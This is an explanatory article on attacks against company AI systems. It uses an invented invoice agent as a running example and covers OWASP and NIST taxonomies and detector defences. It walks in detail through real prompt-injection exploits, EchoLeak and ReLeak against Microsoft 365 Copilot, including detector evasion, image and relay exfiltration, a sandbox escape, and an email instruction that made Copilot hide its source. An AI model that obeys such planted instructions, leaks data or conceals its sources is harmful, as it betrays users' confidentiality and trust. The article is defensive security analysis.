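# Attacks on company AI systems, the security controls against them, and how security, data and AI governance teams share the work

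## What counts as an attack on a company's AI, and who defends against it?

AI security is the branch of computer security that deals with attacks on AI systems. An attack is a deliberate attempt to make such a system act against its owner's purposes, reveal confidential information, or stop working. An AI system includes the model, its data and instructions, its tools, and the accounts and people that use it, and attackers can target any of these. An accidental error, such as a model misreading a blurred invoice, is a quality problem rather than an attack, even if it is expensive.

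The models come in two broad kinds. A predictive model assigns an input a number or a label, such as "spam" or "probably fraudulent". A generative model produces new content. Large language models (LLMs), the generative models behind chatbots, produce text by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the text before it.

Criminals also use AI to attack companies, which is different from attacking a company's AI. A fraudster who uses a chatbot to write an email that fools an employee has not attacked the company's AI. But if the email also contains a sentence that makes the company's AI assistant forward confidential files, the assistant is the target, even if the fraudster wrote the sentence by hand. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, a preliminary draft from the US National Institute of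 Standards and Technology (NIST), put protecting a company's AI under "Secure" and resisting AI-enabled attackers under "Thwart". A third heading, "Defend", covers the AI that a company uses in its own security work. The headings overlap. A spam filter that uses an AI model belongs under Defend, but a sender who learns to get past that model is attacking an AI system. Barbara Cuthill said when NIST released the draft that every organisation will have to deal with all three.

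### The parts of an AI system

In an invented example, a company's accounts department runs an invoice agent. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps by calling tools such as email, databases or code. This one reads suppliers' emails, looks up the matching orders in the purchasing database and prepares payments. A person in accounts then approves or rejects each payment.

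*SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, describes an agent as running in a loop. The agent plans, selects a tool, executes it and updates the stored state, repeating these steps until it reaches its goal, uses up its budget or refuses to continue. An attacker can enter the loop at several points and gains something different at each.

The model is a large file of numerical parameters set during training. Anyone who can alter those parameters can change the behaviour of every application built on the model. Someone who only obtains a copy can still practise attacks on it in private, where the company's logs don't record the failed attempts.

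An LLM's context is all the input it receives before it answers. The invoice agent's context consists of the developer's instructions (the system prompt), the supplier's email and attachment, and the results of earlier tool calls. An attacker can add text to the context to influence what the model produces next, or extract text from it to learn the system prompt and any confidential records in the context.

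Some of that text comes from retrieval, in which the system fetches company documents or records and adds them to the context. A typical retriever converts the query into a list of numbers and searches for stored passages with similar lists. An attacker gains more from being able to write to the store than from sending a single email, because an altered passage can come back whenever someone asks a related question. Retrieval can also leak data without any trickery. Dehghantanha points out that a retriever that ignores access rights may return documents the user has no right to see.

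A tricked model produces only wrong text until a tool acts on that text. Dehghantanha therefore recommends treating an LLM as an untrusted code generator, whose output other software must validate before anything executes it.

Tools in turn act through accounts, whose permissions limit the damage an attack can do. If the invoice agent's account can draft payments but not release them, a successful attack produces a bad draft. If the account can also edit supplier records, the attacker may change a supplier's bank details and collect every later payment, including those a human clerk prepares.

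People who don't use the system can still attack it. Dehghantanha distinguishes five kinds of attacker: an outsider who sends prompts or links, someone who controls content the agent will read, someone who tampers with the agent's components before the company installs them, an insider, and someone who has taken over an outside service the agent relies on. The second kind matters most for the invoice agent, because anyone with an email address can send it content.

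### The classes of attack

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a NIST taxonomy numbered AI 100-2e2025, is the usual reference for naming attacks. It classifies an attack by the type of AI system, when in the model's life the attack happens, the attacker's goal, what the attacker can control, and how much the attacker knows. Knowledge ranges from "white-box", where the attacker knows everything about the model, to "black-box", where the attacker can do little more than submit inputs and watch the results. White-box attackers are rare in practice, but researchers study them to find out how a defence holds up in the worst case.

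**Evasion** happens after training, when the model is in use. The attacker changes an input so that the model misclassifies it. In the classic formulation for images, the attacker starts from an input *x* and looks for the smallest change *δ* that pushes the model *f* to a chosen wrong label *t*:

minimise ‖*δ*‖₂ subject to *f*(*x* + *δ*) = *t*

The double bars measure the size of the change, and people can't see a change that is small enough. Text and computer programs are harder to alter this way because the text must keep its meaning and the program must still run. If the company placed a fraud classifier in front of its invoice agent, a fraudster who retouched a scanned invoice until the classifier passed it would be carrying out evasion.

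**Poisoning**, as defined in the taxonomy, happens earlier, when an attacker interferes with training through the data or by modifying the model directly. Some poisoning degrades the model across the board, and some changes its answers on a few chosen inputs. With a backdoor, the model behaves normally until an input contains a trigger the attacker chose. At the invoice company, someone could add doctored examples to the training data so that the model accepts any invoice with a particular footer.

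Companies also need a word for tampering with the documents a model retrieves or with an agent's stored memory, and people commonly extend "poisoning" to cover both. Vassilev and colleagues themselves use the term "knowledge base poisoning", but they classify it as prompt injection because no training takes place.

**Extraction** is the theft of information through the model. An attacker may steal data, such as passages the model memorised in training, the system prompt, or records in the context. For example, an employee with no purchasing rights might question the invoice agent until it repeats a supplier's confidential prices. An attacker may also steal the model itself by submitting many queries and working out its parameters or architecture from the answers. An outsider who fed the agent thousands of invoices to build an imitation would be trying to extract the model.

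**Prompt injection** is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In the direct form, the attacker is a user of the system who types the text in. A jailbreak is a related attack by users that gets a model to produce what its developer has forbidden. In the indirect form, a third party plants the text in a document, web page, email or tool result, and the user is often the victim. For example, a supplier's email to the invoice agent might include hidden instructions, in white text on a white background, to skip the database lookup and record the invoice as matched.

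That last example is close to ordinary fraud. An invoice with a false account number could fool a human clerk just as well. The white text works only on a machine, because a clerk who found it would wonder why an invoice contained such instructions.

The taxonomy leaves out attacks on the platforms underneath an AI system and refers readers to conventional cybersecurity for those. A company has to defend against them too, because a thief can steal the invoice agent's mailbox password without using machine learning. OWASP's *AI Exchange*, a guide from a software-security community, therefore covers conventional threats to a running AI system alongside attacks through its inputs and attacks during its development.

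### What security controls protect, and how

Security teams traditionally protect three properties. Confidentiality means only those with a right to information can get it, integrity means data and behaviour stay as their owner intends, and availability means the system works when people need it. All three apply to AI. The invoice agent loses confidentiality when it discloses prices, integrity when it prepares a payment to the wrong account, and availability when an email sends it into an endless loop. For generative models, Vassilev and colleagues add a fourth attacker goal, misuse, which means getting round the owner's restrictions on what the model may produce.

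NIST is adapting its general catalogue of security controls to AI, with separate sets for assistants, single agents and groups of agents. It keeps to the traditional three security properties. The project page is titled *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*. The title said "Securing AI Systems" until October 20, 2026, when NIST changed it to comply with a September 29 executive order telling US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".

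A security control is a measure that prevents, detects or limits an attack. A filter that strips invisible text from emails before they reach the model is a preventive control. An alert that fires when a draft payment names a different bank account from the one in the supplier's record is a detective control. An account that cannot release money is a limiting control, because it limits the loss if the model is fooled but does not stop the model from being fooled. The person who approves payments both detects and limits attacks, provided the screen shows enough information to judge each payment.

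In conventional software, preventive controls can stop many attacks. An access rule allows or denies a request based on who is making it and what they want, and the same request always gets the same result. An input check tests data against a format defined in advance, such as digits for an amount or a fixed length for an order number. Both rely on a separation between instructions, which come from programmers, and data, which may come from anyone. Attackers get in where that separation fails. In SQL injection, a decades-old attack on databases, someone types a database command into a form field and the database executes it. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending the database their own command separately from the user's data.

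Vassilev and colleagues compare prompt injection to that flaw, because an LLM receives instructions and data in the same channel. The remedy does not carry over. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token, given all the tokens so far:

*P*(next token | system prompt, email, order record, output so far)

The model receives the developer's instructions and a stranger's email as the same kind of input. Training can make it tend to give more weight to the developer's instructions, but no rule in the software enforces this.

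This makes ordinary checks less effective. An input filter can't rely on a fixed pattern, because an attacker can reword, translate or encode an instruction, and legitimate invoices contain instructions too ("please pay into the account below"). The access rule on the payment system allows the request because the invoice agent is authorized to draft payments, and the rule can't detect that the request originated in a stranger's email. Testing is also less reliable, because systems usually pick each token partly at random, so an attack that fails once may succeed on the next attempt. Turning off the randomness helps only a little, because the model may still answer differently when the sender changes a few words of the email.

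Cryptographers can prove some methods secure under stated conditions, but the machine-learning algorithms in wide use do not yet have comparable proofs, according to Vassilev and colleagues. Most defences were adopted because they worked in trials. Megas and colleagues note that AI vulnerabilities are harder to predict, verify and diagnose than those of other computer systems. Some are inherent in the model or its training data and remain difficult to fix after someone has found them. Detective controls are also fallible, because a second model that screens the first one's inputs may fail on the same attacks. The NIST taxonomy therefore advises designing systems on the assumption that the model "can and will produce malicious output" once attackers can reach it. This makes companies more reliant on limiting controls, which depend on decisions about permissions, data and acceptable uses that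 security staff do not always make.

### The three functions that share the work

A chief information security officer (CISO) runs the security team. The team traditionally protects networks, devices and user accounts, deals with flaws in software, watches for intrusions and leads the response to them. Its staff are used to flaws that a patch can fix. They would ask which account the invoice agent uses, what that account can do and whether an attack would show up in the logs.

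The data governance team decides who owns each set of data, how to classify it, where it came from and who may use it. The team usually covers databases, reports and personal records. It would know that the purchasing department owns the order records and that their prices are confidential. Its rules normally concern which people may read a data set. An agent raises the less familiar question of whether those records may be in the same context as text that anybody outside the company can write.

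The AI governance team is the newest of the three. It sets the company's AI policy, decides which uses are acceptable and keeps the AI inventory, which lists each AI system with its owners, data, tools and risk level. Many of its usual concerns, such as accuracy, fairness and legal duties, arise without an attacker. The team would decide whether software may prepare payments at all and how much the human approver has to check.

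Companies disagree about which of these functions should own AI security, and some questions have traditionally belonged to none of them. For example, security staff scan the supplier emails for malware and suspicious links, and data governance classifies them as business correspondence, but neither team checks whether a sentence in an email could redirect a payment. Similarly, if AI governance approved an agent that could only read orders, and a developer later lets it use the payment form, somebody has to notice that the approval no longer covers what the agent can do.

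Inconsistent vocabulary adds to the trouble. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) lists the need for a consistent AI taxonomy among the main themes, alongside governance challenges. Machine-learning researchers, for example, use the word "privacy" even for the theft of a model's parameters, which a security team would call a breach of confidentiality and a data governance team might not recognise as a privacy matter at all.

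Residual risk is the risk that remains after controls are in place and that someone must accept. Vassilev and colleagues decline to recommend a tolerable level because it depends on the organisation and the use. At the invoice company, somebody has to decide whether the time saved on invoices justifies the chance that a tired approver will approve a fraudulent draft. The security team, the owner of the purchasing data and the AI governance team each have only part of the information that person needs.

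## Which attacks happen most, and how reliable are the counts?

Nobody counts all the attacks on companies' AI systems. Researchers work from partial records of reported software flaws and harms covered in the press, and from expert votes and surveys of managers. OWASP (2026) combined votes with records in its *Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026*, a guide to the most serious security risks in software built on LLMs.

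Earlier editions rested on practitioners' judgement alone. For this one, the project collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, explained in an article by ReversingLabs, a software-security company, that the project built classifiers to read the records, and that 6,639 of them had enough detail to sort. Votes make up three quarters of the weight and records one quarter. In outline:

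score = 0.75 × votes + 0.25 × records

If votes and records are each scored from 0 to 100, a risk with the maximum score from votes and none from records gets 75 overall, while a risk with the reverse gets 25. A risk can therefore reach the top on votes alone, but almost never on records alone. The project leaders chose this weighting because they did not want one noisy year of data to outweigh the votes of hundreds of practitioners.

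Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary by a security vendor, gives the new order and the changes from 2025:

| 2026 | 2025 | Risk | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Prompt injection | Input that changes a model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend |
| 2 | 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | Confidential data reaching people with no right to it |
| 3 | 6 | Excessive agency | More tools, permissions or independence than the task needs |
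| 4 | 3 | Supply chain | Compromised models, data or software from outside the company |
| 5 | 4 | Data and model poisoning | Tampering with the data that shapes a model's behaviour |
| 6 | 10 | Unbounded consumption | Uncontrolled use that runs up costs, stops the service or lets someone copy the model |
| 7 | 9 | Misinformation | False but credible output that people or software act on |
| 8 | 7 | Hidden context exposure (formerly system prompt leakage) | Leaks of instructions, tool descriptions and other text that users should not see |
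| 9 | 8 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Flaws in the numerical search index behind retrieval |
| 10 | 5 | Improper output handling | Other software using a model's output without checking it |

Excessive agency rose from sixth to third, the change on which votes and records agreed most clearly. Jeremy London of Keeper Security told ReversingLabs that most LLM applications were simple chat interfaces or single-step tools when the list began, but many now have memory, tools and permission to act. Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, doubts the ranking. He argues that an AI system needs considerable agency to find and repair its own security gaps, so restricting that agency may leave a company less secure. He objects mainly to the restrictions and offers no count showing that harm from over-powerful agents is rare.

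Unbounded consumption climbed even further, from tenth to sixth. One request to an agent can set off dozens or hundreds of operations, so an attacker can run up a large bill while spending almost nothing. Improper output handling fell to last place even though OWASP widened its definition. Each risk is ranked only against the other nine, so a fall does not mean the attacks became rarer.

Misinformation moved up from ninth to seventh because it ranked near the top among recorded incidents. Voters had placed it near the bottom, and the gap between the two rankings was the widest on the list. Misinformation can also occur without an attacker. In an example from Invicti, a coding assistant invents a software flaw and files an urgent ticket, and an engineer spends three hours looking for the flaw.

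The 6,639 "incident" records mix weaknesses, accidents and attacks. An entry in a vulnerability database normally describes a flaw that somebody found, whether or not anyone used it to cause harm. Dividing one category by the total therefore does not give that category's share of attacks.

### Why prompt injection comes first with so few recorded incidents

*Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026) reports from the OWASP document that prompt injection would not have made the top ten on recorded incidents alone. OWASP says this is because security teams work hard to defend against it, so "fewer clean exploits reach a public database".

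That explanation may be true, but the low count can't confirm it, because the count would also be low if attackers seldom tried. Companies would have to publish how many attempts their controls blocked to show which is right. Wilson himself told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. If so, the models' growing resistance can't explain the low count, although controls outside the model might.

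There is better evidence that databases fail to record prompt injection when it occurs. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) examined security advisories, which are public notices of software flaws, on the code-sharing site GitHub. It found 295 from January 2025 to January 2026 that mentioned LLM components. None had a field to show whether an LLM was involved in the flaw, so the researchers had to review all 133 affected software packages by hand.

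One of these advisories classifies a flaw in the spacy-llm library as code injection. The classification is correct, but it omits how an attacker reaches the flaw, which is through prompt templates and model-generated text. A company's own records could have the same gap. If a sentence in a supplier's email made the invoice agent prepare a payment to a criminal, the accounts department might log it as ordinary payment fraud and never find the sentence.

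Shifat and colleagues then used OWASP's 2025 categories to label a random sample of 100 advisories about software that was definitely or possibly built for LLMs. Supply chain was the most common label, with 44 advisories, followed by excessive agency with 20 and prompt injection with 18. Sensitive information disclosure and unbounded consumption had 17 each. No advisory was labelled as misinformation, which suggests that most of OWASP's misinformation records came from its database of AI harms.

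Prompt injection therefore came third in one count and outside the top ten in the other. Labelling rules may explain part of the difference. Shifat and colleagues allowed several labels per advisory, and 37 of the 100 had more than one. Their overlap figures imply that 13 of the 18 prompt-injection advisories also involved excessive agency or improper output handling. In a typical chain, an attacker's text influences what the model sends to a tool, and the tool runs that output as a command without any software checking it first. A classifier that had to choose one category for that chain might choose the command execution, so the prompt injection would not be counted.

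Victims also have reasons to keep quiet, and the law does not always make them report. *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is ...* (Constantin, 2026) describes a reporting duty under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act that began on September 11, 2026. When manufacturers learn that attackers are exploiting a flaw in a product, they must warn a national response team within 24 hours and send a fuller notification within 72 hours. Because the Act governs products and not how a company deploys an agent, a business that lost money after giving its invoice agent too many permissions would not have to report under this rule, though other laws might apply.

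Attackers may also have easier routes than tricking a model. In six of the supply-chain advisories, the software exposed an important function to anyone who found the server, without requiring a login. Most of the flaws were types that programmers have known about for years, such as letting outside input run as a command. The advisories show that these routes exist, but not how often attackers use them. GitHub's advisories are bound to include many supply-chain problems because they cover software that other people build into their products.

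Finally, the experts may overrate prompt injection. Some of them have a commercial interest in alarm about AI. Wilson is chief AI and product officer at Exabeam, a security company, and OWASP lists security vendors such as F5 and WitnessAI among the project's sponsors. But this interest does not explain why voters ranked prompt injection first, because vendors sell protection against most of the ten risks. The voters' record on other risks is mixed. Their view of sensitive information disclosure closely matched the incidents, but they badly underrated misinformation.

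Poor recording has the most direct support of these explanations. It makes the incident count a weak reason for a company to give prompt injection a lower priority, but it doesn't show that prompt injection is the most common attack. OWASP's first-place ranking doesn't show that either.

### How consistently people and models sort incidents

Even a complete set of reports would leave the problem of sorting them. OWASP relied on software for this, and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) have tested how well a similar method works. In MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently classified the same ten incidents from a public database. The researchers measured agreement on severity with a weighted kappa:

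κ = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

The reviewers' agreement on how serious the harm was scored 0.31, which is conventionally considered only "fair". A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Large disagreements lower the score more than small ones.

Eight LLMs then classified the incidents. On severity, several agreed with the reviewers' final, joint answers at least as well as the reviewers had agreed with each other. But on the risk levels in the EU's AI Act, four did worse than chance. After the researchers clarified the instructions, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, matched the human level on all five classification schemes. The researchers had used the same ten incidents to improve the instructions, so the result may not hold for new ones.

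Sorting incidents by type seems easier than judging their severity. The two people who labelled the GitHub advisories used a detailed guide, and their agreement before discussing their differences was 0.76 on a related measure. Counts of incidents by type are therefore more trustworthy than rankings by harm.

### Catalogues for agents and attack techniques

The LLM list treats the model as a component inside an application. OWASP has a separate *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* for systems in which the model takes actions. More than 100 security researchers contributed to the agentic list, according to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* (2025), and experts from NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute evaluated it before its release in December 2025.

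Security teams can use the list's ten entries for threat modelling, which means working out before deployment how someone might attack a system. For the invoice agent, the team would ask whether a supplier's email could change what the agent is trying to do ("agent goal hijack"), what the agent could do with the payment form ("tool misuse") and whether it could act with a clerk's login ("identity and privilege abuse"). The team would also check the agent's outside components ("agentic supply chain vulnerabilities"), whether it can run program code ("unexpected code execution") and whether a false supplier record could stay in its memory ("memory and context poisoning").

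The remaining four entries concern how agents deal with one another and with people. If a second agent schedules the payments, "insecure inter-agent communication" covers forged messages between the two, and "cascading failures" covers an error that spreads from one to the other. "Human-agent trust exploitation" applies to the clerk who approves whatever the agent recommends. "Rogue agents" are compromised or misaligned agents that do harm while appearing legitimate.

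MITRE ATLAS is a catalogue of the methods attackers use against AI systems. MITRE, a US non-profit, modelled it on ATT&CK, its older catalogue for conventional intrusions. ATLAS groups techniques by the attacker's goal at each stage, such as gaining access or stealing data, and includes case studies that show how the techniques fit together. A security team might pick a case involving a system like its own, repeat the steps with permission, and check which steps appear in its logs.

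OWASP matched its ten LLM risks to nine other frameworks, including ATLAS and ATT&CK, according to an SC Media article produced in partnership with the project. A team can therefore start from a risk on the OWASP list and find the corresponding techniques to test. The number of ATLAS case studies does not show how often attacks happen, because its editors choose cases for what they teach and include researchers' demonstrations as well as real attacks.

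### What surveys of companies can measure

Security vendors often publish surveys in which a large share of companies report an "AI incident". That share depends heavily on what counts as an incident. If the term includes an employee pasting a customer list into a public chatbot, a wrong answer from a model, or an attack that a filter blocked, the figure covers much more than successful attacks.

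The unit also matters. A survey usually counts a company once, however many AI systems it runs. If each system has probability *p* of an incident in a year, and incidents are independent, a company with *n* systems has at least one with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a company has 100 AI systems, each with an independent 1% chance of an incident, its chance of at least one incident is about 63%. A headline that most companies had an incident would be correct, even though about 99% of systems had none. Neither figure is an attack success rate. Calculating that rate requires the number of attempts, which few of the managers who fill in surveys would know.

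Companies that monitor their AI systems more closely also detect more incidents. A firm that logs every action of its agents may report five incidents while a firm with no logs reports none, and the survey would make the careful firm look less secure. The sponsor's interest is another reason for caution, because a company that sells AI security benefits from a broad definition of an incident and an alarming total.

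Breach-cost studies can help a company estimate what a breach might cost, but not how likely one is, because they cover only organisations that have had a breach. The Ponemon Institute does the research for one such study, the annual *Cost of a Data Breach Report*, which IBM pays for and publishes. If 10% of the organisations in a study like this reported a breach involving AI, it would be wrong to conclude that 10% of all companies had one.

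### Ranking threats for one company

Published attack frequencies combine systems that differ greatly in what they can do. After a prompt injection, a chatbot that has no tools and answers questions about opening hours from public web pages can produce an embarrassing sentence, while the invoice agent can prepare a payment to a criminal. The chatbot's owner may reasonably worry more about unbounded consumption than about prompt injection, because any visitor can run up the bill.

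*OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* (Eric, 2026), a Taiwanese blog post, describes a diagram in the OWASP document as three rings. The outer ring contains the attacker's ways in, the middle ring contains weaknesses that make an attack worse, such as excessive agency and improper output handling, and the centre is the final harm. Attacks move inward, but Eric argues that defenders should start with the harm their own system can least tolerate and work outward.

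At the invoice company, that harm might be a payment to the wrong account. The security team would list everything that can cause one, such as the payment form and the supplier records, then check which of these the agent can reach and whose text the agent reads. Prompt injection by email would rank near the top despite the few recorded incidents, because anyone can email the agent and the agent can draft payments.

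Published counts are more useful for choosing among threats that could do similar damage. The many supply-chain advisories, for example, are a good reason to check early for known flaws in the agent's software libraries and to confirm whether its server requires a login. The company also has to rank its threats again whenever the agent gains new permissions, even if the published counts haven't changed.

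## How can an email or document take over an AI assistant?

Before an AI assistant can answer a question about an email, its software has to add the email to the model's context. The invoice agent's program might combine the supplier's email, the order record from the purchasing database, and the developer's instruction to compare each invoice with its order into one sequence of tokens, which it sends to the model. If the email contains an instruction to skip the comparison, the model receives it in the same sequence as the developer's instruction.

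Chat software inserts markers into the context to show where the system prompt ends and where a user's message or a tool result begins, and developers train models to treat these parts differently. But the markers are also tokens, and the model calculates its next token from the markers, the instructions and the email together. A plausible sentence in the email can therefore influence the model more than the markers around it.

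The model cannot ignore every request in an email, because genuine emails such as invoices contain requests too. It has to identify which requests belong to its task, and an attacker tries to make a harmful request look like one of them.

Attackers can also plant instructions outside email. In an example from Dehghantanha, a user asks a coding assistant to find a popular software project and set it up. Someone has added a line to the project's description file telling AI assistants to download and run a program. An assistant that can run commands may follow that instruction, although its user asked only for a routine installation.

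### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

The separation that protects databases from SQL injection is called a parameterised query. Suppose a web page asks visitors for an order number. The program sends the database its command first, with a placeholder where the order number will go:

SELECT * FROM orders WHERE order_number = ?

The database works out what the command does before it receives the visitor's text, and then uses that text only as a value to look up, however it is worded. A visitor who types a command gets no result, because no order has that number.

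An LLM has no such placeholder, because it has to interpret the email to do its job. David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned in December 2025 that many experienced security professionals miss this difference, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. The NCSC does not disclose most of its staff's surnames, according to The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away*.

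David C points out that engineers have fixed the root cause of other problems in which systems confuse data with instructions. Some ARM processors, for example, tag areas of memory by purpose and enforce the separation. An LLM has no separate data and instructions to tag, because inside it there is "only ever 'next token'".

### The argument that the risk is permanent

David C suggests treating prompt injection as a confused deputy problem. A confused deputy is a program that an outsider can trick into using access rights the outsider doesn't have. A supplier can't draft payments at the invoice company, but the agent can, so a supplier who writes the right email can get a payment drafted. In ordinary software, a programmer can fix this flaw by making the program check who is behind each request. An LLM can't reliably check this, because it produces each request from everybody's text mixed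 together. David C therefore calls it an "inherently confusable deputy".

Companies should treat prompt injection as a residual risk and distrust any product that claims to "stop" it. They should rely more on ordinary software that limits what the system can do, and log failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably need several tries. An LLM may be a poor choice where the remaining risk is unacceptable. David C fears that prompt injection will follow the same course as SQL injection, which researchers described in the 1990s but which peaked around 2010, after many websites had come to depend on unprotected databases.

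An LLM's design cannot guarantee that it will resist injected instructions, but we cannot infer from this how often a well-trained model will fail. No rule inside an LLM enforces grammar either, yet current models rarely write an ungrammatical sentence. If training made successful injections equally rare, most companies could accept the remaining risk. They already accept a similar risk with clerks, who receive instructions and data through the same channels and occasionally act on a fraudulent letter.

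The comparison with grammar is weak because nobody profits from making a model write bad grammar, whereas an attacker searches for the few inputs on which it fails. The comparison with clerks is also weak. One clerk's mistake doesn't make other clerks fall for the same letter, but thousands of companies may use the same assistant, so an email that works on one company's assistant may work on the rest. David C accepts that failure rates could fall and says only that there is "a good chance" of never having a proper cure. The disagreement is therefore largely about how models perform against people who try hard to fool them, which researchers can measure.

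### EchoLeak, an attack that needed no click

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions using their emails, files and Teams chats. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, told Microsoft that an outsider could steal data from Copilot by sending one email. They named the flaw EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). The attack was "zero-click", meaning the victim did not have to open the email or click on anything. They only had to ask Copilot a question later.

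*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) explains how the attack got past several controls. One was a Microsoft detector meant to keep injected instructions away from the model. It missed the attack email because the researchers had worded it as a request to the human recipient and never mentioned an AI.

The email then had to enter Copilot's context. Because Copilot retrieves only material related to the employee's question, the researchers wrote a long email that touched on many common office topics, so that many different questions would match some part of it. Copilot did not exclude a stranger's email when answering questions about internal business.

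At that point the context held both the company's data and the stranger's instructions to pick out the most sensitive information in the context. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", in which untrusted text makes a model use trusted data without the user's consent. Copilot's access rules had worked as designed, since the employee had a right to read everything Copilot retrieved. But those rules did not check who had written the instructions.

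The researchers also had to get the data out, and Copilot could not send emails. The injected instructions therefore told it to include a web address containing the stolen data in its answer. Microsoft removed links to outside sites from Copilot's answers, but its filter recognised only one of the ways to write a link. The user would still have had to click a link, so the researchers used an image instead. A browser requests an image as soon as the answer appears, and that request contains the stolen data.

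The Copilot page also had a content security policy, a list of the sites from which a browser may load images. The attacker's site was not on the list, but the list included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch outside addresses on request. The browser contacted that service, which passed the data to the attacker. The researchers had first found a similar route through SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service, but it worked only if the victim accepted an invitation.

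Copilot normally cites the documents it used for an answer, which might have revealed the email. But the email included an instruction not to mention it, and Copilot complied.

Microsoft fixed the EchoLeak flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and announced it on June 11. Customers had nothing to install, and Ravia knows of no setting that would have protected them earlier. Microsoft scored the severity at 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers, so EchoLeak shows that such a theft was possible but not how often criminals attempt one.

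It was also less new than its publicity suggested. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about LLMs, called it an extended variant of leaks already found in a dozen products. Those leaks usually required the victim to click a link.

Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, analysed which measures might have stopped the attack, but did not reproduce it or run experiments. They expect labelling outside text would have helped against the injected instructions but would not have stopped the automatic leak. They think a stricter list of allowed image sites would have stopped the leak, as would asking a person to approve the use of outside content. The list is an ordinary web-security control that works the same way whether or not an attacker has fooled the model.

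### ReLeak, the same product in 2026

On December 3, 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) disclosed three more zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. The attacks came from the same research team, which had become Cato AI Labs after Cato Networks bought Aim Security. Each attack again began with an unread email that Copilot retrieved while answering an ordinary question. Microsoft's protections against injected instructions blocked none of them, according to *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026).

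The attacks differed in how the data left the company. One used an image, as EchoLeak had, and relayed the data through Microsoft's Bing search service. Bing was already on the list of permitted image sites that Ravia published in 2025. In June, ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* (2026) had described another Copilot flaw, SearchLeak, which also let data out through Bing but required the victim to click a link.

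Another attack used Copilot's ability to create Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files. Copilot saved a file containing a link with confidential data in it, and Microsoft's servers requested the link while processing the file in the background. Antipov (2026), in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* ("You don't even need to open the email"), reports that this happened one to eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if nobody opened the file.

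The remaining attack used the code interpreter, which lets Copilot run small programs in an isolated environment. Microsoft guarantees in its documentation that no network traffic enters or leaves such environments. The researchers broke the isolation and sent data directly to an outside server. The flaw's severity score was raised from 7.4 to 8.6.

Cato reported the flaws between July 29 and August 20. Microsoft fixed the code interpreter flaw on September 17, the file flaw on November 11 and the Bing flaw on November 15, so two of the three fixes took roughly three months. Cato knew of no victims. It complained that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak, though it sells AI security products and has a commercial interest in saying so. Microsoft fixed all three flaws, and two of them depended on abilities that give an assistant new ways to send data out.

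A company may also struggle to notice this kind of theft. In an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, which OpenAI fixed in August 2025, a crafted email made the assistant send inbox data to an attacker's website. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the request came from the service itself, so the victim's browser and the company's monitoring of its own devices might record nothing. The same was true of ReLeak's file attack, in which Microsoft's servers made the request.

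### Defences that act on the text or the model

A detector is a separate model that reads text before or after the main model and blocks whatever it classifies as an attack. Three well-known examples are Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard and PIGuard. Their developers all started from BERT, a small language model, and trained it on a mixture of harmless prompts and known attacks (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, *The Attacker Moves Second*, 2025). A company can add a detector without changing its main model. But training a good one is difficult because large collections of real attacks are scarce, as Ravia notes.

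The main drawback of a detector is false alarms. If the invoice company receives 2,000 genuine emails a day and its detector wrongly blocks 1% of them, someone has to release 20 emails every day. A stricter detector would catch more attacks but also block more genuine emails. Nasr and colleagues found that detectors already raised more false alarms than the other defences they tested.

Some detectors test how a model behaves after reading a text. Data Sentinel gives an LLM a secret word and asks it to repeat the word while ignoring the email. If the LLM doesn't repeat it, the email has probably changed its behaviour. The Data Sentinel paper reports that this method missed almost no attacks. MELON runs the agent once normally and once with a harmless summarising task in place of the user's request. If the agent attempts the same tool call both times, the call probably came from the text it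 read and not from the user. The second run adds cost and may add delay.

Marking outside text takes fewer resources. The software puts special characters or tags around the text, and the system prompt defines anything inside them as data. Microsoft reportedly found that this makes injection harder. David C. Nasr and colleagues instead describe Microsoft's method, Spotlighting, as marking the trusted text so that the model pays more attention to it. In both versions, the marks are tokens in the same context as the rest of the text. A related method, Prompt Sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the outside text so that the model does not lose track of it. Both methods lengthen the prompt slightly and need no retraining.

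Both looked effective on AgentDojo, a set of simulated agent tasks with attacks planted in the data. Nasr and colleagues ran the benchmark's fixed attacks against them, and the attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time.

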